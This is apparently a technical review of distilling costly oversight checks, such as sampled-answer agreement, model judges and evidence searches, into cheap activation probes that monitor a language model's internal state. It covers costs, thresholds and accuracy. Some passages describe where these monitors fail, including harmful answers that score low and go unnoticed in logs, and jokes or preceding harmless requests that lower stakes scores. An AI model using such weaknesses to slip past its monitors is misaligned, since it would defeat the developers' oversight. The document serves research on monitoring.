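# Distilling costly oversight checks into cheap monitors of a model's internal state

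## What a costly check is and how a cheap monitor could stand in for it

A large language model can produce fluent text that is false or unsafe to act on, so developers check its output while the model is in use. An inference-time oversight check takes a prompt and the model's response and returns a verdict, such as probably right or probably wrong, or harmless or harmful. "Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. These checks are part of the wider subject of monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended.

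Four kinds of check are relevant here. To check agreement among samples, the developer asks the model the same question several times and distrusts the answer if the replies differ in meaning. A model judge is a second language model that reads the exchange and grades it. An evidence search looks up web pages or documents and compares the answer's claims with them. In a debate or panel, several models argue over the answer or vote on it.

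All four are expensive, mostly because they run a language model again, often many times. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that sampling costs five to ten times as much as answering once, and that searching for evidence can add both cost and delay. A judge as capable as the model it watches can double the total cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). Even so, using a language model to monitor AI agents is now common practice, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

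Alternatively, a developer can run the costly check in advance on thousands of responses, keep the verdicts, and train a very small classifier to predict them from numbers the model already computes while answering. Only the classifier then runs in live use. Whether this can work depends on whether those numbers contain enough information to predict the verdicts.

### Activations and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) typically has around 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes a result from the current vector and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds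 that result to the current vector. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, or hidden state, written *h* below. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process. The model already computes these activations to generate text, so a monitor can use them as input without extra computation to produce them.

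A probe is a small classifier trained on activations while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the results to get w·h, and then adds *b*. The sigmoid function σ converts this total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Geometrically, *w* marks a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. Training finds the *w* and *b* that make *p* high on examples labelled 1 and low on examples labelled 0.

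The term "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who fitted a separate linear classifier to the features of each layer of an image classifier in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, a popular image network at the time, the probes' error rate in naming the object in a photograph fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured, improving at nearly every step. Later layers cannot hold more information about a photograph than its pixels do, but Alain and Bengio argued that the network makes that information more usable. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion next to a file printed as computer code, which holds more information than the picture but would not help a person in time.

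They also pointed out that a probe's labels need not be the ones the network was trained on. An experimenter can fit a probe to any label, including the verdict of a costly check, to test whether a layer holds usable information about it. Researchers have since extended probes from image networks to language models and put them into products. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect attempts at cyber misuse.

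### From the check to the monitor

In machine learning, distillation usually means training a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Here the teacher is the costly check, which is a whole procedure rather than a single model, and the student is the distilled monitor.

1. Collect prompts, let the model answer each one, and store the activation at a chosen layer and token.
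2. Run the costly check on every answer and record its verdict as 0 or 1.
3. Fit a probe that predicts the verdict from the stored activation, keeping some examples back for testing.
4. In live use, let the model answer once, compute *p*, and act if it is too high. The costly check no longer runs.

Kossen and colleagues followed this procedure almost exactly. They stored one activation from the model's ordinary answer, sampled ten more answers, and measured how much those ten differed in meaning, which is called semantic entropy. They then split the entropy scores into high and low and fitted a linear probe to predict the category from the stored activation, so no human had to label which answers were right.

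A much larger and more recent case is *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI. They had a language model label each passage of a conversation by working through a fixed graph of policy questions, which took several calls per passage. If the model was uncertain, the procedure moved on to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it issued a label only when all the reachable outcomes agreed. Alfano and colleagues then used just over a million labelled passages to train a probe, a small neural network of about 350,000 parameters with a memory of earlier tokens. The probe scores every token as the monitored model processes it.

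A probe may fail to stand in for a costly check because it lacks the material the check uses, such as ten separate answers, a web page, or a second model's written reasoning. The probe has only the activations from a single run, and it can predict the check's verdict only to the extent that those activations contain something correlated with it. For sampling, there is a decent argument that they do. How much a model's answers vary is a property of the model, so Kossen and colleagues expected its internal state to encode that variation, and to encode it more readily than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. This argument does not apply to a web page that the model has never processed. A probe trained on the verdicts of an evidence search can at best detect whatever inside the model tends to accompany claims that fail the search.

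### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A probe returns a score, and somebody has to decide which scores require action. Suppose a monitor scores ten answers, and the costly check would reject four of them.

| Costly check's verdict | Monitor's scores |
|---|---|
| Reject (4 answers) | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Accept (6 answers) | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

The monitor flags an answer when its score is above a cut-off called the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four bad answers, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the six good ones, a false-positive rate of about 17%. At 0.75, it flags two of the bad answers and none of the good ones, so the rates fall to 50% and 0%.

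Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. For a monitor that flags bad answers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. For example, four bad answers and six good ones make 24 pairs. If the bad answer scores higher in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

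A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at the false-positive rates a real service could tolerate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 on datasets unlike the training data. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Even that rate means 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless requests, which is a lot for a busy service.

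The word "calibration" has two uses in this literature. In one, scores are well calibrated if they work as probabilities, so that about 80% of answers scored near 0.8 are bad. AUROC does not measure this, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked. Halving every score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.875, but the worst answer would then have a misleadingly low score of 0.475.

The developer calibrates the threshold in a separate step, by running the monitor on harmless examples kept out of training and picking the threshold that flags no more than a chosen share of them. Alfano and colleagues aimed to flag 5% of harmless sessions. A false-positive rate depends on the traffic as well as the monitor. At the threshold they chose, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in their main test set and 0.56% in a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions.

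### What the substitution saves, and what it doesn't

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in running a language model is two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) traces the rule to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and notes that it leaves out the part of attention whose cost grows with the square of the text's length. For short answers that hardly matters. Take the 7-billion-parameter model again, and a check that samples ten extra answers of 100 tokens each:

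2 × 7 billion × 100 × 10 = 14 trillion operations

Comparing the answers' meanings may add as many as 90 runs of a smaller model, because ten answers form 45 pairs and Kossen and colleagues tested pairs in both directions. A linear probe on one activation needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations. The sampling check needs about 1.7 billion times as many operations.

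That ratio is a little unfair, since it compares writing ten new answers with a single probe reading. A probe that scores all 100 tokens of the original answer needs about 800,000 operations. A judge the same size as the model needs 1.4 trillion just to read those tokens, or about 1.7 million times as many. This agrees with the six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues found for their own probes. Kramár and colleagues, whose best probes are small neural networks, report savings of more than 10,000-fold. The probe's computation is negligible by any of these figures.

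The amount of arithmetic a probe needs does not fully determine how much it slows a live service, though. Alfano and colleagues measured their probe on a live serving system with 64 simultaneous users, holding back each generated token until its score arrived. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the four that ran the model. Deployment also requires new software. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) reports that most tools for reading activations serve offline research and do not run inside the engines that handle production traffic, and it presents an open-source library meant to fill this gap.

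The costly check still has to run on the whole training set to produce the labels. For 10,000 answers, the sampling check above takes 140 quadrillion operations, the same as for 10,000 live answers. So, counting arithmetic alone, the monitor has saved as many operations as the labeling took once it has screened as many answers as it had training examples, which could take minutes for a popular service.

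The storage needed depends heavily on how many activations the developer keeps. At a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, one activation takes about 8 kilobytes, and 10,000 of them fit easily on a phone. Keeping the activations for every token of a 100-token answer at all 32 layers takes 26 megabytes. Alfano and colleagues' training conversations totaled 2.1 billion tokens, and storing a single layer's activations for them at the same width would take about 17 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

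The last kind of recurring work comes from changes to the model, because a probe's weights fit one model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, froze the probes, changed the models in twelve routine ways and tested the probes again. After quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits to save memory, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. After fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the fine-tuning method. The damage often took little work to undo. In a targeted trial, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 stale cases without any new labels.

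A developer who switches to an entirely different model must collect new activations. The developer must also rerun the costly check if its verdicts describe the model and not just the text, as verdicts based on agreement among samples do.

None of these costs looks prohibitive for a large service, so the case for a distilled monitor depends on how much accuracy it loses and how anyone would notice its failures. In the 2024 experiments of Kossen and colleagues, the probes were slightly less accurate than the sampling check on unfamiliar kinds of question, and the check was itself an imperfect guide to which answers were wrong. Once the costly check stops running, developers have nothing to compare the monitor's scores with, and a harmful response with a low score looks the same in the logs as a harmless one. Developers can still run the check when the monitor's score is inconclusive, an arrangement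 called a cascade, but this would not catch a bad answer with a clearly low score.

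## Learning from agreement among sampled answers

Agreement among a model's own answers is the easiest check to turn into training labels, because it requires no answer key or outside evidence. The premise is that a model gives the same answer every time if it has learned a fact, and different answers if it is making one up. For example, a model that hasn't learned the capital of France might answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. The premise fails for confident errors, which a model repeats on every attempt. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the check barely beat guessing (an AUROC of 0.58) on questions about popular misconceptions.

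### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and then measures how much they vary. Comparing their wording would not work, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would count as different answers. Kossen and colleagues computed semantic entropy in three steps.

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 1 the model draws tokens with exactly the probabilities it computed, and close to 0 it almost always takes the most probable one.
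2. Sort the answers into clusters. A smaller language model judges whether one answer entails another, meaning that the other must be true if the first is. A new answer joins an existing cluster if it and an answer already there entail each other, and otherwise starts a cluster of its own. Entailment has to hold both ways because "She was born in Paris in 1970" entails "She was born in Paris", but the reverse is false.
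3. Take the share of answers in each cluster, written p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute the entropy of those shares.

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If six answers share one meaning, three share another and one stands alone, the result lies in between:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

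The score is for the question as a whole, so in this example the answer that six samples support and the answer that only one supports both get 0.90. Another version of the formula weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Kossen and colleagues instead counted answers, which also works for models whose probabilities are unavailable.

### How noisy the labels are

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how a model's answers vary. Suppose that over thousands of attempts at a question, the model's answers would split 70/30 between two meanings, which gives a true entropy of 0.61 nats. If the developer labels a question "high" when its entropy is above 0.55, this one should be high, but the label it gets depends on how many of the ten samples have the less common meaning.

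| Samples with the less common meaning | Estimated entropy (nats) | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8% | low |
| 1 | 0.33 | 12.1% | low |
| 2 | 0.50 | 23.3% | low |
| 3 | 0.61 | 26.7% | high |
| 4 | 0.67 | 20.0% | high |
| 5 | 0.69 | 10.3% | high |
| 6 or 7 | 0.67 or 0.61 | 4.6% | high |
| 8 or more | 0.50 or less | 0.2% | low |

The "low" rows add up to about 38%, which is how often the label is wrong. Taking a hundred samples would cut this to about 8% but use ten times as much compute. For a question with a clear-cut answer, such as one with a true split of 95/5, ten samples give the wrong label about 1% of the time.

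The estimates are also too low on average. For the 70/30 question, the average over all possible draws is 0.56 nats, while the true value is 0.61, because small samples tend to under-represent rare meanings or miss them. Statisticians call the counting formula a plug-in estimator because it uses the observed shares in place of the true ones. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) accounts for the missing meanings by estimating how many meanings the model could produce.

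A probe can still learn a lot from labels like these. If a thousand training questions had a 70/30 split and similar activations, about 616 would be labeled "high", and a well-fitted probe would give all thousand a score near 0.62. The labeling mistakes average out across questions, so the score identifies each question as borderline, which a single batch of ten samples can't do reliably. The same noise is harder to avoid in testing. If the test labels also come from ten samples, even a probe that predicted the true entropy perfectly would appear to make mistakes on borderline questions.

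### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues split the entropy scores into two classes at a threshold γ. For each possible γ, they calculated the average entropy of the questions on each side, then added up the squared distances of all the questions' entropies from their own group's average. They chose the γ with the smallest total, a rule borrowed from regression trees. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2. A cut between 0.3 and 0.9 gives groups with averages of 0.1 and 1.1 and a total of 0.12. Moving the cut one question either way raises the total to 0.54. These two-class labels also compared well with soft labels, which keep some of the gradation in entropy.

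To get the probe's input, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one answer by taking the most probable token at every step. They stored its activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and at the last token of the answer. A probe that works at the end of the question takes even less compute to use, because a service could decline a doubtful question without generating an answer. The probe was a logistic regression, the linear formula given earlier, with standard settings.

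They tested the probes on four sets of questions, covering trivia, biomedicine and general knowledge, with five models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters. The AUROC for predicting whether entropy was high or low ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 at the end of the answer, depending on the model and the question set, and was slightly lower at the end of the question. Much of the information about how a model's answers would vary is therefore available before it writes the first word. The probes also worked when the models answered in full sentences of about 100 characters instead of phrases of about 15.

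Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, the biomedical set, where probes for the smaller Llama 2 did very well even in the earliest layers, before the model had done much processing. BioASQ was the only one of the four sets with many yes/no questions, which Kossen and colleagues thought was the likely cause. A yes/no question has only two main answers, so its entropy can hardly exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A probe can therefore score well by recognizing the form of the question, without any information about whether the model has learned the answer.

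To find out whether the probes did more than that, they ran an experiment with TriviaQA, which comes with passages that contain the answers. When they added these passages, which they normally left out, the smaller Llama 2's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of the chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, fell too, although its training data had contained no passages. A probe that had learned only to recognize types of question should not have reacted this way, since the questions were the same. This is good evidence, although it comes from one model and one set of questions. A stricter test would also add irrelevant passages of the same length, to rule out a reaction to longer prompts.

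### From predicting entropy to detecting errors

Entropy is useful to a developer mainly because it helps find wrong answers. The obvious alternative is a correctness probe, trained on the same activations with labels for whether each answer was right. Kossen and colleagues compared how well the two probes detect wrong answers. On kinds of question included in training, they performed about equally. Across models, the entropy probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.020 below the correctness probe's to 0.028 above it. On kinds of question left out of training, the entropy probe did better for every model. Its lead was 0.022 for the larger Llama 2 writing full sentences and 0.105 for Mistral 7B writing short answers.

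Kossen and colleagues offered two explanations for this lead. The first is their original argument for entropy labels, that activations reveal a model's own variability more readily than its correctness. They supported it by showing that entropy probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness probes predicted correctness. The second is that correctness probes learn features that work only in one dataset, such as a topic on which the model usually fails. Both could be true, and the experiments do not separate them. The lead was especially large on BioASQ, so the form of the questions may also explain some of it.

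Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still detected errors better than the probes did. A group at Oxford has since measured this gap on newer models in two studies. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four. All were open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on familiar kinds of question.

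| Study | Questions | Sampling check | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips, Wu and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Phillips, Wu and colleagues | MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |
| Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues | BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues | MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

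The entropy probe scored 0.035 to 0.092 lower than the check that supplied its labels. It also scored lower than the correctness probe in four of the five rows, so an answer key now seems to be the better source of labels for a developer who has one and expects familiar questions. The reason to use entropy labels is either the lack of an answer key or the transfer to unfamiliar questions that Kossen and colleagues found in older models.

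More training data might narrow the gap between the probe and sampling, as Kossen and colleagues expected. On TriviaQA the gap was 0.081 with 700 training questions and 0.045 with 4,000, though the two studies also used different models. Both read the activation only at the end of the question, which had been the slightly weaker position in 2024. The gap also varied widely between models. In the study of four models, it was 0.161 on TriviaQA for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.004 for Gemma 3 4B. Each of these figures comes from about 150 test questions, so they are imprecise, but a developer can't assume that the average gap will apply to a particular model.

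### PINOSE and the value of a better teacher

Since the check runs offline, it can be more thorough than any check a live service could use. *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) bases its system, PINOSE, on this idea. PINOSE labels individual answers instead of questions, and it used Llama 2 7B for nearly all the work.

1. People wrote a set of seed questions. The model generated more questions in the same style, and some of those joined the seeds as examples for the next round.
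2. The model answered each question nine times, at temperature 1 and with varied instructions.
3. The model then compared each answer with each of the other eight and returned "consistent", "neutral" or "non-consistent". It made every comparison seven times, with different worked examples in the prompt.
4. A majority vote over the seven rounds settled each comparison, and a majority vote over the eight comparisons settled the label. Neutral verdicts counted as abstentions, and Zhang and colleagues dropped cases without a clear majority.

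With no abstentions, an answer is labelled "true" only if at least five of its eight comparisons are consistent, so at least six of the nine answers must share its meaning. Each label takes 56 judgements. The final training set had 20,000 triplets of question, answer and label, which required about 1.1 million judgements. The probe was a small two-layer network that read one activation, at the last token of the answer.

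Zhang and colleagues compared PINOSE with SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023. SelfCheckGPT samples extra answers while the service is running and measures how consistent they are with the answer in question. Here it also used nine samples, with a small entailment model to judge consistency. Human annotators marked Llama 2 7B's answers to 1,000 questions from each of three sets.

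| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINOSE, AUROC | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.833 |
| SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | 0.774 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| PINOSE, seconds per answer | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| SelfCheckGPT, seconds per answer | 2.530 | 2.210 | 2.050 |

The distilled monitor was about a hundred times faster than the online check it was meant to replace, and more accurate. Its accuracy advantage was smaller when the researchers fixed a threshold and counted correct verdicts. On TriviaQA, the monitor was right 73.8% of the time and the check 72.1%. This is still surprising, because a student is normally somewhat less accurate than the teacher it copies.

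Zhang and colleagues suggested that the probe did better because its training covered thousands of varied inconsistencies, while SelfCheckGPT has only the answers to the current question. They also suggested that activations carry more information than the text of the answers, and that gathering many reviews offline improves the labels.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments most directly support the explanation that the probe beat SelfCheckGPT because it learned from better labels. The probe worked best when its labels came from seven rounds of review, whereas SelfCheckGPT's strategy corresponds to a single round. It also improved steadily as the number of answers per question rose. The experiments don't show whether the probe can beat the full seven-round review that produced its labels, because the baselines don't include running that review on the test questions.

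Some evidence supports the explanation from variety. The probe did better when trained on 1,000 questions from the same source as the test than on 5,000 from other sources. Generated questions could make up for the mismatch, but only with roughly 3,000 to 10,000 of them, depending on the test set. More and broader training data clearly helped the probe, though these trials did not compare the probe with a live check.

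The study does not isolate how much the activations contribute. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two other models, using answers and labels that Llama 2 7B had produced. On Natural Questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.811 for Llama 2 13B and 0.813 for Mistral 7B. When those models did the reviewing themselves, the figures rose only to 0.817 and 0.814. If the labels worked because they described a model's private uncertainty, labels from a different model should have been noticeably worse. PINOSE's probes seem instead to have learned something about the plausibility of a written answer that several models represent in similar ways. A developer who switches models may therefore be able to keep labels of this kind and recompute only the activations.

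### Can a student beat its own teacher?

The self-distillation study by Phillips, Wu and colleagues includes the direct comparison that PINOSE lacks. They sampled 32 answers to each question and used a separate model to convert each answer into a vector representing its meaning. The teacher's score was the spread of the 32 vectors. The student, a small network, took the activation at the end of the question as input and predicted the distribution of those vectors as a blend of several bell curves. The student's score was the spread of this predicted distribution.

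On TriviaQA, the student detected wrong answers better than its teacher for four of the seven models, with an average AUROC of 0.708 against 0.699. On MMLU, the teacher did better for six of the seven. Phillips, Wu and colleagues attribute the student's successes partly to smoothing. When all 32 answers match, the teacher's score is zero whether they are right or wrong. The student gives such questions different scores because it has learned from many similar questions on which the answers did vary. This is similar to the averaging of noisy labels in the 70/30 example.

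However, this teacher was weak. Semantic entropy, a different way of measuring disagreement among samples, had an average AUROC of 0.804 on the same questions, and on average no student in either Oxford study matched it on TriviaQA. Averaging can evidently make a student better than a crude or noisy check, but the results so far give little reason to expect the same with a good check.

Because the student predicted the whole distribution, it could also score a specific answer by how likely it was under the prediction. For most of the models, it could tell the real answer to a question from an answer to some other question with an AUROC above 0.95. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was only 0.52 to 0.62, so it had learned much more about what kind of answer to expect than about which answer was correct.

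Companies that train large models could get labels of this sort with little extra computation. Phillips, Wu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, a standard stage of training, already has a model answer each prompt many times. A developer could reuse those answers instead of sampling new ones.

### Programs, agents and reasoning models

Most of these results concern short factual answers, for which two-way entailment is a sensible test of agreement. It works poorly for programs, because two programs can look completely different and do the same thing, while changing a single character can break a program. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, therefore clustered sampled programs by behaviour. They used symbolic execution, which traces what a program would do with whole classes of input instead of one input at a time. They then trained small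 neural networks on the activations of three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters to predict whether entropy was high or low.

The probes' AUROC for predicting entropy ranged from 0.62 to 0.89, about the same as for factual questions. But entropy predicted poorly which programs worked. The correlation between the probe's score and passing the tests was between −0.20 and −0.48, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. Much simpler measures based on token probabilities did at least as well.

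Rakasi and colleagues also had the models rewrite a program, up to five times, until the probe's score fell below a threshold. The share of problems solved fell in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. They report that the procedure often replaced a working program with a broken one. Some of these figures are uncertain because one of the two benchmarks had only 31 test problems, so a drop of 3.2 points there is a single problem. On the other, which had 155, the changes were −3.2, −3.9 and +5.8 points. It is fair to conclude that the probe didn't help, but less safe to conclude that it did harm.

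Clustering by behaviour works only for output that a computer can execute. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) uses a more general method, which converts each sampled output into a vector and picks the output at the centre of the largest cluster. Compared with picking an output at random, this raised accuracy by up to 4 points on programming problems and up to 17 on mathematics. The vectors can also come from the model's own activations, though accuracy is then usually a point or two lower. The method still needs many samples, so it takes too much compute to be the monitor, but it could be another teacher. It could supply agreement labels for essays, summaries and other output that entailment handles poorly.

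Agreement also remains informative for AI agents, which take many steps and use tools before they answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied agents built on four models, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude. Answering only when three separate runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four, although the agents then answered only 54% to 62% of the tasks. A majority vote over the three runs added at most 2 points. Because running an agent three times takes a lot of compute, a distilled version of this check is more attractive for agents than for trivia questions.

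*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method of Kossen and colleagues to an agent that searches the web. The probe learns to predict whether the agent's sampled answers have high or low semantic entropy, using activations from the point at which the model has processed the search results and is producing its final answer. Those activations may reflect whether the search found little or the pages contradicted each other. The probe therefore has more information than it would if the check consulted web pages that the monitored model had never processed.

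Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, would be an obvious next target because sampling them repeatedly takes so much computation. Ten samples of 10,000 tokens take at least a hundred times as much arithmetic as ten samples of 100. The closest work on these models trains probes on correctness, not agreement. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that such probes carried over from one set of mathematics problems to others, but not reliably from logic puzzles to mathematics. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) is closer to predicting agreement. Its probe predicts what share of a model's attempts at a problem will be correct, and its predictions matched the actual shares reasonably well for Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on or off. Because this method already samples several attempts at each problem, an agreement probe could be trained by comparing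 those attempts with each other instead of with an answer key. It would be worth testing whether that probe transfers better from logic to mathematics.

### Making the sampling itself cheaper

A developer can get the benefits of agreement with fewer than ten extra answers by improving the statistics instead of training a probe. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) took this approach in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. The counting formula treats the observed share of each meaning as its true share. Ciosek and colleagues instead started with a range of possible shares and used Bayes' rule to update it with each new sample. To account for meanings that had not yet appeared, they used data from 200 other prompts on how many different meanings the answers to a question usually have.

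They also used the probability that the model assigns to each answer it writes, which the counting formula ignores. If the first sampled answer had a probability of 0.9, its meaning would have a probability of at least 0.9. Even if nine other meanings were possible, the entropy could not exceed 0.54 nats. With the threshold of 0.55 from the earlier example, one sample would be enough to determine the label.

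The method estimates both the entropy and how uncertain that estimate is, so sampling can stop early on easy questions and continue on hard ones. On average, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% as many samples as the earlier method to reach the same AUROC in detecting wrong answers. The improvement was greatest with few samples. For Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA, two samples per question gave an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.699 for the counting formula. Five samples gave 0.792, compared with 0.775 for the formula.

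The estimator often remained competitive using only one sample, which brings the compute it needs closer to a probe's. It still requires one extra answer per question, because the sample is drawn at a higher temperature than the answer being tested. But it doesn't need access to activations, so developers can use it on a model they reach only through a provider's interface, if that interface returns token probabilities.

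Ciosek and colleagues note that their ideas and entropy probes can work together. If the 59% figure carried over to labelling, a developer preparing 10,000 training questions could sample about 59,000 answers instead of 100,000. Or the developer could keep all ten samples per question and label borderline cases like the 70/30 split more accurately.

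## Learning from model judges and evidence searches

A semantic entropy label describes one particular model, so it can stop applying when that model changes. A label recording that an answer gives the wrong date for a battle stays correct whichever model wrote the answer, because it describes the world. Users mostly care about factual errors, so labels about the world are closer to what a developer wants to detect, but they can be harder to distil, depending on where the deciding evidence is.

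A judge deciding whether a conversation concerns something dangerous mainly needs the conversation, which the monitored model has also processed. A judge deciding whether an answer follows from a document needs the document, which the developer may have put in the prompt. But a web search can find pages that the monitored model never encountered, even in training.

### Judging the stakes of a conversation

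McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write and label the training conversations for their high-stakes probes, and to label the test sets. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, particular words in the text gave the label away. They therefore had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o scored every message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence, and the researchers dropped those with middling stakes or low confidence. They also trained a simple word-counting classifier and removed messages that it could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". This left about 8,000 examples, according to a summary by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues.

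The student was a probe on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. It learned which tokens to weight most heavily and gave each conversation one score. The probe needed about 16,000 operations per token. A judge with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations per token, about a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion.

On the six test sets, which included medical notes and real users' requests, the probe's average AUROC was 0.91, about the same as judges with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to act as judges, scored higher than the probe. Adding 32 labelled examples from the same sources as the test conversations raised the probe's average to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than every judge tested.

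That last result needs some caution. GPT-4o supplied the test labels, so the AUROC measures agreement with GPT-4o. Some of the gain from 256 examples may come from learning GPT-4o's threshold for a particular kind of conversation, which the 70-billion-parameter judge had no chance to learn. The labels look reasonable, since human annotators agreed with them 86.7% of the time and with each other only 77.6%. But the researchers also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, which a live service can't do.

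The probes tended to underestimate the stakes: among conversations with a given score, the share that GPT-4o labelled high-stakes was usually larger than the score implied. A developer can correct for this by setting the threshold on labelled examples, but no threshold helps with cases the probe ranks wrongly. In hand-written tests, the word "emergency" was enough to make a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit score as high-stakes. Jokes lowered the scores of serious requests, and so did placing a request for help with harassment after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The probes also did worse than almost all the judges on conversations about mental health, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Missing evidence can't explain these failures, because the monitored model had processed the same text as GPT-4o.

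Judges can also check an AI agent's reasoning for loops and dead ends. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) replaced a judge that added about 11% overhead with a probe that added no measurable overhead. The probe's best AUROC was 0.840, but 35 labelled examples are too few to make that figure reliable.

### Checking an answer against a supplied passage

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, studied a check that needs a document. A hallucination is content that a model makes up. They had Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, answer about 15,000 questions from SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, with the relevant passage in the prompt. Some questions in the collection have no answer in the passage, and the right response is to say so.

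The researchers labelled each answer in two ways. In the first, they checked whether the model's answer contained the reference answer and, if it didn't, measured how similar the two were in meaning. For questions without an answer, they searched for phrases such as "cannot determine". In the second, they had Mistral 7B judge whether the passage fully supported the answer. They stored both labels but trained the students on the judge's verdicts.

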